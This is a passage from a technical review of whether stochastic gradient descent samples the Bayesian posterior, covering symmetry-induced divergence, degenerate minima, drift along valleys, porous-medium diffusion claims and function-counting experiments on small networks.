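The points with |u| = |w| form two lines, which have zero area in the plane of u and w. The posterior has a density, so it gives these lines probability zero, while SGD's stationary distribution puts all its probability on them. The KL divergence between the two distributions is therefore infinite in both directions. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that SGD is likely to fail to approximate the posterior when the model has symmetries, and suggest removing the symmetries before using SGD for this purpose.

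The argument holds only for an infinitely long run. If the initial weights have a density, the weights still have one after any finite time. In the example with C0 = 1, the divergence KL(q‖f) of SGD from the posterior rises by only about 1 every 1,000 steps.

It also requires all the noise to come from minibatches. If one adds isotropic noise with 1 per cent of the minibatch noise's variance at v = 1, the imbalance has a stationary standard deviation of about 0.2 instead of zero, and the divergence is finite. The same calculation applies to SGLD, which will explore too little of the curve if its minibatch noise is much stronger than its injected noise.

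The minibatch noise must also be nonzero at the minimum. If the model fits every example exactly, C0 is zero there and the imbalance stops decaying at whatever value it has reached. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, consider such perfect fits irrelevant to large language models because the available text far exceeds the size of the models.

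A further restriction matters more for real networks. If u and w are vectors, the law becomes

d(‖u‖² − ‖w‖²)/dt = −T(uᵀC1u − wᵀC2w)

where C1 and C2 are built from the covariances of the derivatives with respect to the products u_i w_k. The right-hand side is zero when the total gradient noise on u equals that on w, which need not happen at equal norms. Because C1 and C2 depend on weights that keep fluctuating, the balance point itself moves and the imbalance lags behind it. The stationary distribution can then have a positive width in every direction, in the same way that random kicks to a particle's velocity also spread out its position. The infinite divergence is therefore established for chains of single weights, but does not follow automatically for ordinary layers.

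The ReLU experiment by Ziyin, Li and Ueda fits this general version. They trained a network with 20 inputs, 200 hidden units and 20 outputs to reproduce its Gaussian inputs, using targets with added noise. The norms of the two layers became only approximately equal, while the two noise terms in the law came into balance.

The 2024 paper extends the result to other continuous symmetries, such as those of the matrix products in attention layers. Along each symmetry curve, the noise drives the weights toward a single point, which may lie at infinity. In experiments on matrix factorisation, SGD reached the predicted solutions, while gradient descent from the same starting weights ended an order of magnitude away from them.

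### An exact stationary distribution

Once the weights are balanced, u² = w² = |v| and the diffusion reduces to an equation for v alone. For v > 0 its stationary density is

p(v) ∝ v^(−3/2) C0(v)^(−1) exp(−(1/T) ∫ L′(v)/(v C0(v)) dv)

The factor v^(−3/2) and the v inside the integral, both absent from the earlier one-weight formula, appear because the effect of a step on v depends on the size of u and w. Ziyin and colleagues solve the more general case of a diagonal linear network, which sums the outputs of parallel chains of weights, for any number of chains and layers. With two layers, the density of the total v does not depend on the number of chains.

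For standard normal x and y = x + ε, where ε is standard normal noise, the integral gives

p(v) ∝ v^(1/(6T) − 3/2) (2(v−1)² + 1)^(−1 − 1/(12T)) exp(−arctan(√2(v−1))/(6√2 T))

At small T this density peaks near v = 1 − 3T, although the loss is lowest at v = 1. Near v = 0 the density behaves like v^(1/(6T) − 3/2), which becomes infinite at v = 0 when T > 1/9. When T ≥ 1/3, its integral is also infinite. All the probability then concentrates at v = 0, where the network outputs zero for every input.

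Ziyin and colleagues describe this collapse as a phase transition. It happens because, near zero, each step multiplies v by a random factor. A gain of 50 per cent followed by a loss of 50 per cent leaves 75 per cent of the original, so noise in the factor makes v shrink. In the example, the gradient raises log v at a rate of 4 and the noise lowers it at a rate of 12T, so v shrinks once T exceeds 1/3. Their correction for finite step size lowers the threshold to 1/4 for batches of one example. A posterior has no such transition, because raising its temperature only spreads it out. Under SGD, the variance of v instead falls to zero as T approaches the threshold, an effect they call fluctuation inversion.

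The model also breaks ergodicity, meaning that the proportion of time a long run spends in each region can depend on where it starts. If u and w both start at zero, they stay there. A run that starts with u = −w stays on that line, where v cannot become positive, and moves towards zero even though the best v is 1. Any mixture of the density above and a point mass at zero is also stationary, so the stationary distribution is not unique. If there are several two-layer chains, the ratios between their products continue to depend on the starting point. With more layers, the noise makes the products of all the surviving chains equal.

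### Linear networks with full weight matrices

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, replace the chains with L full matrices. A fixed teacher matrix generates the labels, possibly with added noise of variance σ², and the network learns the teacher's singular directions one after another. They track how strongly the network reproduces each direction. This strength starts near zero and should reach the teacher's singular value s for that direction. They assume balanced layers and no interaction between directions. When they tested the second assumption on SGD, most interactions stayed small, but a few peaked while the network was learning a direction.

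Without label noise, the gradient noise vanishes at s, and their stationary distribution is a single point, the same one that noiseless gradient flow reaches. With label noise, it is approximately Gaussian. For squared error with a factor of ½, its variance is

(TL/2) σ² s^(2 − 2/L)

The experiments used 12 × 12 matrices, a teacher with singular values 1, 0.7 and 0.4, a learning rate of 0.005 and a batch size of 1. Without label noise, the final strengths for the largest singular value clustered at 1, whereas isotropic noise produced a wider spread. Label noise with variance 0.1 gave a roughly Gaussian spread. For two layers, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.022.

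Corlouer and colleagues suspect that SGD converges to a point even with label noise. The exact solution for two weights does not support this, because its density has a positive width below the critical temperature.

SGD does not sample the posterior here, even though its distribution is Gaussian. With the uncorrelated, equal-variance inputs used in these experiments, a posterior based on many examples has about the same variance in every learned direction. In a two-layer network, SGD's variance is proportional to the direction's strength s, so it is 2.5 times as large for s = 1 as for s = 0.4. These strengths are part of the function the network computes, so SGD and the posterior differ here in their predictions as well as in their weights.

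### Networks that ignore the scale of their weights

Normalisation layers create a different symmetry. They rescale their inputs to a standard size, so multiplying all the preceding weights by a positive number changes nothing, and the loss depends only on the direction of the weight vector. The gradient is perpendicular to that vector, so each gradient step makes it longer, while weight decay makes it shorter. For small steps, the two effects cancel at a length r given by

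r⁴ = T Tr C̄/(2κ)

where C̄ is the gradient noise covariance for weights of length one and κ is the weight decay.

Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, assumed that this noise has the same strength c in every direction perpendicular to the weights. The direction of the weight vector then follows a Gibbs distribution on the loss, with density proportional to exp(−2r²L/(cT)). Their equations match those of an ideal gas, with weight decay as the pressure and r²/2 as the volume.

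In this model, SGD and a tempered posterior with a Gaussian prior have the same distribution over weight directions at a suitable β. They differ only in the length of the weight vector, which is fixed under SGD and varies under the posterior. Length doesn't affect predictions, so the two distributions over functions are identical, even though the KL divergence between the weight distributions is infinite.

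Sadrtdinov and colleagues tested the model on a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights, which they trained on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The noise strength c varied with these settings. When they used its measured value, the predicted length agreed closely with experiment except at the largest learning rates and weight decays. They also tested a prediction about the entropy H of the weights, which measures how widely they are spread:

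∂H/∂log η − ∂H/∂log κ = (d − 1)/2

The two sides agreed to within about 3 per cent.

These successes are little evidence that the directions follow a Gibbs distribution on the loss, because the formula for the length depends only on the total noise, not on its shape. Itin (2026) showed in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* that the entropy relation follows from symmetry alone. If one multiplies the initial weights by α and the learning rate by α², and divides the weight decay by α², the weights at every later step are exactly α times the original ones. This raises the entropy by (d − 1) log α, which gives the relation without assuming anything about the noise's shape or detailed balance. Sadrtdinov and colleagues acknowledge that real noise is anisotropic, and for real networks they replace the loss in the Gibbs formula with an unknown potential.

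Itin also measured successive weights in convolutional networks and found that their statistics changed when he reversed their order, which would not happen in equilibrium. But finite steps can produce such an asymmetry even if the underlying diffusion is in equilibrium, so the result does not show that the noise's shape causes the asymmetry.

### The same function at every point of the curve

The main reply to the infinite-divergence argument is that all points on a symmetry curve compute the same function. A posterior sample with u = 10 and w = 0.1 makes the same predictions as SGD's balanced weights u = w = 1, so a mismatch along the curve need not be a mismatch in predictions. It does not change the local learning coefficient either. Rescaling is a smooth, invertible map that leaves K unchanged, so the coefficient is the same at every point of the curve. (Degeneracy that does not come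 from a symmetry can differ from one minimum to another.)

However, the position along the curve affects how the function changes during further training. In the two-weight model, a gradient step changes v in proportion to u² + w², which is 2 at the balanced point and about 100 at the unbalanced one. Near the minimum, the variance of v is proportional to the same sum. While the imbalance lasts, the predictions of a run near u = 10 and w = 0.1 therefore fluctuate with about 50 times the variance of those of a balanced run. This difference would appear even if we compared only the functions.

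## Does SGD prefer the more degenerate minima, as the posterior does?

Minima with equal loss can have different learning coefficients λ if no symmetry connects them. The free-energy formula implies that, as the number of examples n grows, the posterior concentrates on the minima with the smallest λ. Among minima with the same λ, it concentrates on those with the largest multiplicity m, at a logarithmic rate in n.

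In small models, gradient noise is weaker at degenerate minima, so SGD tends to stay at one once it arrives. The same effect can trap SGD at a minimum that is not the most degenerate one. It is still a mechanism of the kind that *My impression of singular learning theory*, a sceptical forum post, fails to find. The post accepts that singular points dominate the posterior but sees nothing that would attract SGD to them.

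### Noise that vanishes at the minimum

Take a model with one weight that outputs w^k for every input. The correct output is 0, but each label carries a random error ε with variance σ². The loss on one example is ½(w^k − ε)², so up to a constant the expected loss is L = w^(2k)/2, and λ = 1/(2k). The gradient on one example is kw^(k−1)(w^k − ε), which has variance

C(w) = σ²k²w^(2k−2)

For k = 1 the noise is constant. For k ≥ 2 it vanishes at the minimum, because the output there does not respond to small changes in w and a wrong label therefore cannot move the weight. The one-dimensional stationary formula gives

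ρ(w) ∝ w^(−(2k−2)) exp(−w²/(kσ²T))

For k = 1, this is a Gaussian with variance σ²T/2. For k ≥ 2, its integral near w = 0 is infinite, so no stationary density exists and the diffusion converges to the minimum. With k = 2, log|w| falls at an average rate of at least 2σ²T. At σ = 1, η = 0.1 and S = 10, a typical |w| shrinks by a factor of e in 500 steps or fewer. Without noise, it would shrink as the inverse square root of time.

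Under a flat prior, the posterior of the same model is proportional to exp(−nw^(2k)/(2σ²)), and its width is of order n^(−1/(2k)). For k = 2, σ = 1 and 10,000 examples, the density falls to 1/e of its peak at |w| ≈ 0.12. Both distributions concentrate on the degenerate minimum, but SGD's has zero width.

As a result, if a loss has one quadratic and one degenerate minimum, and SGD can leave the quadratic one, all runs end at the degenerate minimum. This agrees with SLT's prediction for large n. If both minima are degenerate, each traps SGD, so where a run ends depends on where it started, not on which minimum has the smaller λ.

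The calculation so far uses the expected loss. On a fixed training set the labels have an average ε̄, typically of size σ/√n, and for k = 2 the training loss is ½(w² − ε̄)² plus a constant. If ε̄ is positive, the minima are at w = ±√ε̄ and are not degenerate, while w = 0 is a local maximum. But the SGD noise still vanishes at w = 0, and near it log|w| changes at an average rate of 2(ε̄ − σ²T). SGD therefore collapses onto the local maximum whenever T exceeds ε̄/σ². With σ = 1 and ε̄ = 0.01, a typical size for 10,000 examples, SGD at T = 0.02 goes to w = 0, the degenerate minimum of the expected loss. At T = 0.001 it fluctuates around one of the two ordinary minima of the training loss. Whether SGD goes to the degenerate point thus depends on how T compares with 1/√n.

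### Experiments with one and two weights

In the post *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Corlouer and Macé (2024) ran SGD on four losses of this kind. Their models output Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial and x is a standard normal input, and the labels are pure standard normal noise. The expected loss is ½Q² plus a constant, and every single-example gradient is a multiple of ∇Q. The table gives Q² for each model. The table's λ values are half those given by the post's formula, because the formula omits a factor of ½.

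| Q² | λ at the less degenerate minima | λ at the most degenerate minimum | What SGD did |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ | 1/2 at −w₀ | 1/4 at w₀ | moved to w₀ |
| (w + w₀)⁴(w − w₀)⁶ | 1/4 at −w₀ | 1/6 at w₀ | stayed in its starting basin |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | 1/2 on the line w₁ = 0 | 1/3 at the origin | drifted along the line towards the origin |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | 1/4 on the line w₁ = 0 | 1/4 at the origin, with m = 2 | stuck on the line |

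The first experiment used w₀ = 1.8, a learning rate of 0.01, a batch size of 20 and a dataset of 10,000 examples. Corlouer and Macé started 10,000 runs at random points between −w₀ and w₀, so about a third began in the basin of the sharp, quadratic minimum. Almost all of that third escaped to the degenerate minimum within 500 steps, and the fraction still in the sharp basin fell exponentially.

This resembles the posterior's preference but has a different cause. At the top of the barrier, w = −w₀/3, the derivative of Q is zero, so every example's gradient vanishes. The diffusion therefore has no noise there and can never cross, whatever the temperature. SGD crosses only because its steps are large enough to jump over the barrier. The curvature at the sharp minimum is h = 16w₀⁴, about 168, so ηh is 1.68, not far below 2, where gradient descent becomes unstable. According to Corlouer and Macé,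 a rare batch first throws the weight up the steep outer wall, and the large gradient there carries it over the barrier on the next step. From w = −2.3, for example, a single full-gradient step lands at −0.54, just past the barrier at −0.6.

Their tests of different settings fit this account. Escape required a learning rate above about 0.007 and w₀ above about 1.6, which at the first experiment's settings means ηh slightly above 1. Batch size had little effect. Raising the barrier made escape easier, because in this model a higher barrier comes with a sharper minimum. By contrast, in the crossing-time formulas given earlier, where noise carries the weights over the barrier, a higher barrier makes escape much slower.

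SGD therefore left the sharp minimum because of the minimum's curvature, not its λ. A quadratic minimum with a tenth of the curvature would have the same λ of 1/2, but SGD could stay in it at this learning rate. For models that fit every example exactly, Engel and a co-author, in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, use a Lyapunov exponent to characterise which global minima are stable under SGD. The exponent is the average rate at which the logarithm of a small deviation grows. With one weight, it is the average of log|1 − ηh_B|, where h_B is the curvature of the loss on a random batch. It depends on the learning rate and the curvature, and a minimum with a positive exponent repels SGD even though its loss is zero.

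In the second experiment both minima were degenerate, and no run escaped from −w₀, with or without momentum. Here too the noise vanishes at the top of the barrier. The curvature at −w₀ is zero, so the runs don't overshoot, and the noise steadily shrinks their distance to −w₀, which makes escape less likely over time. More runs ended at the more degenerate minimum than at the other, but only because its basin was wider and more runs had started in it. The posterior, by contrast, eventually concentrates completely at the more degenerate minimum.

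### A valley with one steep direction

With two weights, SGD can move between minima without crossing a barrier. In the third experiment, every point of the line w₁ = 0 has minimal loss, and near this line the loss is about ½w₂⁴w₁². The valley is narrow far from the origin and widens towards it. On the line the noise pushes only across the valley, in the w₁ direction, with variance w₂⁴. The curvature in that direction is also w₂⁴, so w₁ fluctuates with variance T/2 everywhere along the valley. Whenever w₁ is away from zero, the loss slopes towards the origin along w₂. Averaging this slope over the fluctuations gives

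dw₂/dt = −2w₂³ · (T/2) = −Tw₂³

Although the noise has no preferred direction, it produces a steady drift towards the most degenerate point. In the experiment, 1,000 runs started at random points on the line. After 5,000 steps, they had moved towards the origin but had not reached it. Corlouer and Macé conjecture that SGD and the posterior both concentrate at the origin in the limit.

The drift slows sharply as w₂ shrinks. With η = 0.01 and S = 20, w₂ takes about 300,000 steps to fall from 1 to 0.5, and each further halving takes four times as many steps as the one before. The posterior's preference is also mild at realistic sample sizes. The mass near the origin grows relative to the mass on the rest of the line as n^(1/2−1/3) = n^(1/6), which is a factor of 10 for a million examples, up to constants.

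In the fourth experiment, the loss near the line is about ½w₂⁴w₁⁴. Every example's gradient is zero on the line, so a run that reaches it stops. Runs that start nearby approach the line, and the slope of the loss along w₂ is proportional to w₁⁴, which shrinks so fast that they move only a finite distance along the line. In 1,000 runs with η = 0.01 and S = 20, the weights remained spread over the whole line, while the posterior concentrated increasingly around the origin as n increased.

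Corlouer and Macé treat this as a case where SGD fails to follow SLT. It does fail, but by less than it seems, because λ is 1/4 both on the line and at the origin. Only the multiplicity differs, so the posterior concentrates at the origin at a logarithmic rate. With a flat prior on |w₂| < 1 and 5,000 examples, the posterior density along the line is about 2.8 times as high at the origin as at |w₂| = 1. Half of the posterior lies within 0.1 of the origin only when there are on the order of 10¹³ examples.

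For models of this form, Corlouer and Macé show that the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian at a minimum, so the noise does not push SGD along degenerate directions, which they call sticky. They note that their models have only one or two weights and are linear in the data, and that large language models usually stop training before they reach any minimum.

### Theorems about drift along a set of minima

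Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, proved that such drift occurs much more generally. They assume that the minima form a smooth surface and that the Hessian has the same number M of positive eigenvalues everywhere on it. The remaining eigenvalues are zero and correspond to directions along the surface. As η goes to zero at a fixed batch size, SGD's position after a number of steps proportional to 1/η² converges in distribution to a diffusion that stays on the surface. Crossing a barrier would take a number of steps exponential in 1/η, so for small η the drift within one basin happens first.

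The direction of the drift depends on the noise. With fresh random errors in the labels at every step, C = cH on the surface for some constant c, and the limit is a deterministic flow along the surface:

dw/dt = −(cT/4) ∇ Tr H

SGD thus reduces the sum of the curvatures. In the valley of the third experiment, Tr H is w₂⁴ and c is 1, which gives the drift −Tw₂³ derived above.

With isotropic noise of variance c, the weights also perform a random walk on the surface, and the drift becomes −(cT/4) ∇ log|H|₊, where |H|₊ is the product of the positive eigenvalues. (The paper prints this coefficient as ½, but its general theorem gives ¼.) If the surface is bounded, the stationary density along it is proportional to |H|₊^(−1/2). The posterior under a flat prior has the same density, since |H|₊^(−1/2) measures the valley's width at each point.

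Label noise and the posterior can therefore rank minima differently by flatness. Suppose two curvatures vary along the surface, from (1, 1) at one point to (0.1, 3) at another. The posterior density is 1.8 times as high at the second point, because the product of the curvatures is smaller there. Label noise favours the first point, where their sum is 2 instead of 3.1. The posterior also remains spread over the surface, while the flow converges to a stationary point.

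We cannot tell from this theorem whether SGD prefers a smaller λ, because λ equals M/2 at every point of such a surface. The assumptions exclude exactly the points where λ changes. The flow can still move towards those points, as it does in the valley.

Another example in the paper is a linear regression in which each of d coefficients has the form u_j² − v_j² and only κ of the true coefficients are non-zero. The sum of the curvatures is essentially the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, so SGD with label noise finds the sparse solution from on the order of κ log d examples. Gradient descent needs on the order of d examples if it starts from very large weights, where the model behaves as if it were linear in them. The Hessian has rank κ at the sparse solution and rank n at points where all the weights are non-zero. But a lower rank does not imply a smaller λ. For the loss a²b², the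 rank drops from 1 to 0 where the lines a = 0 and b = 0 cross, but λ remains 1/2.

The result also requires label noise. When a network fits a fixed training set exactly, ordinary minibatch noise is zero and the drift stops. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) covers the part of such a run before the network fits the data. Under its assumptions, SGD with label noise and a vanishing step size approaches the zero-loss set exponentially fast.

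Larsson removes the assumption that the minima form a smooth surface, but only for isotropic noise. He allows any real-analytic loss and divides its minima into strata, each containing the points that share the same λ and m. In the limit of weak noise, the weights move within a stratum until they meet a more singular one (with a smaller λ, or the same λ and a larger m), and then continue there.

His main example is the loss x₁^(2k₁)x₂^(2k₂), whose minima are the two coordinate axes. Suppose that the weights are on the x₁-axis. The coordinate x₂ fluctuates quickly around zero, and for isotropic noise of variance c the average loss is cT/(4k₂), wherever on the axis the weights are. The slope of the loss along x₁ is 2k₁L/x₁, so x₁ follows

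dx₁ = −(cT/2)(k₁/k₂)(1/x₁) dt + √(cT) dW

The pull towards the origin grows without bound as x₁ approaches 0. If k₁ is larger than k₂, the x₂-axis has the smaller learning coefficient λ, 1/(2k₁) compared with 1/(2k₂) on the x₁-axis. The weights reach the origin in finite time, move onto the x₂-axis and stay there. If k₁ = k₂, both axes have the same λ, but the origin has multiplicity 2, and the weights stop there.

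Isotropic noise gives the Gibbs distribution, so its stationary distribution favours the more singular strata. Larsson adds a description of how the weights get there. With the loss ½w₂⁴w₁², c = 1, η = 0.01 and S = 20, weights that start at w₂ = 1 on the line w₁ = 0 take 200,000 steps on average to reach the origin under isotropic noise. With label noise, the pull towards the origin fades as the weights approach it instead of growing, and they never reach it.

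Larsson derives a candidate for the limiting motion on each stratum, but says he has not proved that the diffusion converges to it or that the motions on different strata join into a single process. He says his method does not cover noise with C = H, a case he considers particularly interesting, or networks with non-analytic activations such as ReLU. The gap between training loss and expected loss also remains. It can matter a lot, since the training loss in the w² model above may have no degenerate minimum.

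### SGD as diffusion through a porous medium

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) make the most direct claim that SGD follows the posterior at degenerate minima. They start from the slow diffusion late in training described earlier, in which the distance R from the starting weights grows more slowly than √t. They compare the low-loss region of weight space to the pores in clay, where dead ends and narrow channels slow the spread of water.

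Their equation for the density p of the weights is

𝒟ᵅp = ∇·(D∇p + γp∇L)

where D is the strength of diffusion and γ the strength of the loss's pull. The symbol 𝒟ᵅ stands for a fractional time derivative of order α between 0 and 1. It is a weighted average of all past rates of change, in which older ones count for less, so the process has a memory that slows it down.

Two exponents link this equation to SLT. One is λ, which Hennick and De Baerdemacker treat as the fractal dimension of the pores. The other is the spectral dimension d_s, defined by the volume of weight space that SGD has visited by time t, which grows as t^(d_s/2). A relation from the physics of porous media then gives

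R ∝ t^(d_s/(2λ))

From this they derive an effective diffusion strength D_ξ = ξ^(2−2λ/d_s), where ξ is the length scale over which they average out small irregularities. Wherever D_ξ is approximately constant, the stationary density is

p(w) ∝ exp(−γL(w)/D_ξ)

If L is the training loss and the prior is flat, this is a tempered posterior with β = γ/(nD_ξ). Hennick and De Baerdemacker conclude that SGD samples the posterior, adjusted for how easily it can reach each region.

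The fractal exponents affect this conclusion only through the value of the temperature. In a stationary state the density does not change, so a time derivative of any order is zero and the memory drops out of the equation. This leaves ordinary diffusion with constant isotropic noise, which always gives a Gibbs density. The result also holds only within a region where λ is constant, because D_ξ depends on λ, so it can't determine how SGD divides its time between minima with different λ.

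The argument then depends on replacing the noise covariance by a single number. Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume that the covariance is proportional to η/S times the Hessian, nearly all of whose eigenvalues are close to zero. They show that the covariance is arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity for small enough η/S, but this is because the whole matrix shrinks to zero. The matrix s·diag(100, 1) also approaches a multiple of the identity as s goes to 0, yet the noise variance remains 100 times as large in one direction as in the other. The shape of the stationary distribution depends on that ratio, and a covariance with only a few eigenvalues that aren't close to zero is far from isotropic.

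Their experiments test how fast the weights move and whether SGD's solutions match samples from the posterior. To test the first, they continued training three small language models for 1,000 steps on TinyStories, a data set of simple stories. They also fine-tuned three image classifiers, first with Adam and then with 2,000 steps of SGD. The learning rate for SGD was 10⁻⁵ throughout.

| Model | λ | d_s | Growth exponent of R, d_s/(2λ) |
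|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 32 | 21.4 | 0.33 |
| TinyLlama-15M | 76.1 | 48.3 | 0.32 |
| TinyStories-33M | 39.3 | 38.7 | 0.49 |
| ResNet-18 | 72.1 | 0.57 | 0.004 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.5 | 0.62 | 0.004 |
| VGG-16 | 159.7 | 0.14 | 0.0004 |

The theory predicts that d_s is at most λ, and all six models satisfy this. But Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated d_s by fitting a straight line to log R against log t and multiplying its slope by 2λ. For positive λ, d_s is therefore at most λ exactly when the slope is at most ½, whatever λ is. A slope below ½ also has the simpler explanation given earlier, that only the steep directions have settled. For ResNet-18, the slope of 0.004 means that R grew by about 3 per cent between steps 1 and 2,000, as the weights had almost stopped moving at such a low learning rate.

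Two further results are evidence against d_s being a property of the loss landscape. Across 50 networks trained on MNIST that differed only in their random initialisation, the estimates of λ all lay between 18 and 24, but d_s ranged from −0.3 to 15.5. With Adam instead of SGD, TinyStories-1M had a d_s of 36.6, above its λ of 32. Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that the theory is less consistent for adaptive optimisers.

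The comparison with the posterior used "moons", an artificial data set of two interlocking crescents, with 512 points. The team trained 500 copies of a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, using batches of 128, a learning rate of 0.01 and 200 epochs. They discarded runs that had not converged and approximated the posterior with SGLD. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared the share of SGD solutions in each cluster with the share of SGLD solutions. The raw shares differed, and SGD favoured one cluster. After tempering with ξ = 0.5, the KL divergence between the two sets of shares was only 0.009.

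This close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose the value of ξ that brought the theoretical distribution close to SGD's observed one, as measured by another KL divergence. They also started the SGLD chains from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest λ. Each chain ran for about 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and a chain that stays near its starting point cannot measure how much posterior mass the other clusters hold. A stronger test would fix ξ in advance and start the chains at random points.

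SGD also probably had not reached a stationary state. The runs lasted 800 steps, or 8 units of time in the diffusion, so directions with curvature below about 0.1 had not settled. The conference abstract refers to SGD's local steady state "if it exists". Hennick and De Baerdemacker leave stationary states with probability currents to future work.

### Do training and the posterior pass through the same stages?

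The evidence so far compares minima of equal loss, but SLT also predicts which minimum the posterior prefers when the losses differ. Suppose solution B has a lower loss than solution A but a larger λ. With n examples, B's free energy minus A's is roughly −nΔL + Δλ log n, where ΔL and Δλ are the absolute differences in loss and λ. The posterior therefore prefers the simpler A when there are few examples and the more accurate B when there are many. The switch happens where n/log n = Δλ/ΔL, which is at about 9,100 examples for Δλ = 1 and ΔL = 0.001.

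Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, asked whether SGD makes the same switches during training. Their network compresses several inputs, few of which are active at once, into fewer hidden units and then reconstructs them. With two hidden units, it can arrange the inputs as the corners of a regular polygon, and such polygons are critical points of the loss. SGD stays near one critical point for a while, then moves quickly to another.

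For a network with six inputs and two hidden units, every known transition during training lowered the loss and raised λ. If we ignore the constant terms in the free energy, each therefore has a Bayesian counterpart at some positive sample size. Murfet, a coauthor of the paper, explained in a forum comment that at large sample sizes a rise in λ is the only real requirement for such a counterpart. A transition that lowered both the loss and λ would have no Bayesian counterpart, because the posterior would prefer the new solution at every large sample size.

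The test could have failed, but it is not very demanding. SGD tends to lower the loss, and more accurate solutions are often more complex, so we would expect both changes even if SGD were unrelated to the posterior. The match in order is a stricter test. If training passes through the solutions in the same order as the posterior does when n grows, then Δλ/ΔL must increase from each transition to the next. Chen, Lau and colleagues point out that their free-energy comparison is more reliable for transitions at large n, because the constants it neglects matter less there.

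These transitions also run opposite to the drift along valleys, because the network moves to less degenerate solutions as the loss falls, just as the posterior does with more data. That agrees with SLT but doesn't show whether SGD prefers a smaller λ at equal loss. Larsson cites this work, along with later studies such as Furman and Lau's, as growing evidence that SGD prefers singular solutions. The transitions relevant to that claim are those in which λ falls while the loss stays about the same.

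Later work has looked for similar stages in larger models. According to Corlouer and Macé's review, plateaus in the estimated λ of a two-layer transformer mark the boundaries between stages in learning to use examples from the prompt. This shows that λ changes as the network acquires new abilities, but not that the posterior would go through the same stages. The earlier comparison by Lavie, Fischer and colleagues is more direct, because it tested both Bayesian sampling and Adam on the same attention network.

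## Do trained networks compute the functions the posterior favours?

On small classification tasks with clean labels, SGD and an approximate posterior mostly produce the same functions, with similar frequencies. The match weakens when some training labels are random. On larger networks, ensembles trained with SGD predict differently from carefully sampled posteriors. All these studies compare predictions, so they avoid the infinite divergence that symmetry can cause between distributions over weights.

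### How to count functions

Two training runs almost never end at the same weights, but they can end at the same function if functions are defined coarsely enough. Mingard and colleagues use two-class tasks with a test set of 50 or 100 examples, and treat two networks as the same function if they give every test example the same label. They train each network from random initial weights until the first epoch in which it classifies the whole training set D correctly, then record its test labels. P_SGD(f | D) is the fraction of runs reaching zero training error that end at the function f.

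The posterior probability P_B(f | D) involves no training. If P(f) is the probability that weights drawn from the prior compute f and P(D) the probability that they fit the training set, then

P_B(f | D) = P(f)/P(D)

for every f that fits the data. The likelihood here is 1 for a network without training errors and 0 for any other. SLT's posterior, by contrast, still distinguishes between networks without errors, because it prefers those with lower cross-entropy.

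Random weights hardly ever fit a real training set, so Mingard and colleagues approximate the network by a Gaussian process. When the layers of a random network become infinitely wide, its outputs on any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with a covariance determined by the architecture. Conditioning a Gaussian on the training labels takes only linear algebra. For squared error, they sample test outputs from the resulting posterior, with a noise variance of 0.002, and convert them to labels by their sign. Cross-entropy requires a further approximation, expectation propagation, which makes the probabilities less accurate.

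### The match on clean labels

In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even from odd digits in 10,000 MNIST images. They trained it a million times with SGD on squared error and drew a million samples from the Gaussian process posterior. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the posterior samples. A few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of each distribution, and a function's probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process.

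They found similar correlations for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), a recurrent network on IMDb film reviews and a small network on 301 radar measurements of the ionosphere. The number of training runs ranged from 10,000 to a million. Adam, Adagrad, RMSprop and Adadelta, which adapt the step size for each weight, also gave distributions close to the posterior. On MNIST, the match improved as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

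Changing the optimiser or batch size caused smaller differences. Adam and Adagrad produced nearly the same distribution of functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed from each other. With Adam and cross-entropy, the average test error rose from 1.13 per cent at a batch size of 32 to 2.20 per cent at 128 and 2.67 per cent at 512. Multiplying the learning rate by four at batch size 512 reduced the error to 2.14 per cent and made the most frequent functions about as probable as at 128. With squared error, larger batches generalised better, so the effect of more gradient noise on the learned functions depends on the loss.

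These runs stop as soon as the training error reaches zero, so they do not test whether SGD has a stationary distribution. Mingard and colleagues attribute the match to the volumes of regions in weight space. If a function occupies a huge volume of weights, SGD is also likely to reach it from many starting points. When the volumes of two functions differ by a factor of 10¹⁰, it hardly matters if SGD favours one of them by an extra factor of ten, but when the volumes are similar, that extra factor determines which function SGD is more likely to find.

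An experiment with 20 per cent of the training labels randomised supports this explanation. The posterior spread over many more functions, and the match was much weaker. On 50 test images, the functions that both methods found made up 99.3 per cent of the posterior samples but only 24.3 per cent of the training runs. Part of this gap is a sampling effect, since a spread-out distribution produces many functions only once. But sampling cannot explain the difference in average error, which was 13.4 per cent for the trained networks and 5.8 per cent for the Gaussian process.

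### What the counts leave open

Agreement on a few dozen of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible labelings of 100 images is less remarkable than it looks, because any method with 98 per cent accuracy concentrates on very few labelings. If its mistakes on different images are independent, about nine tenths of its probability falls on the 170,000 or so labelings with at most three mistakes.

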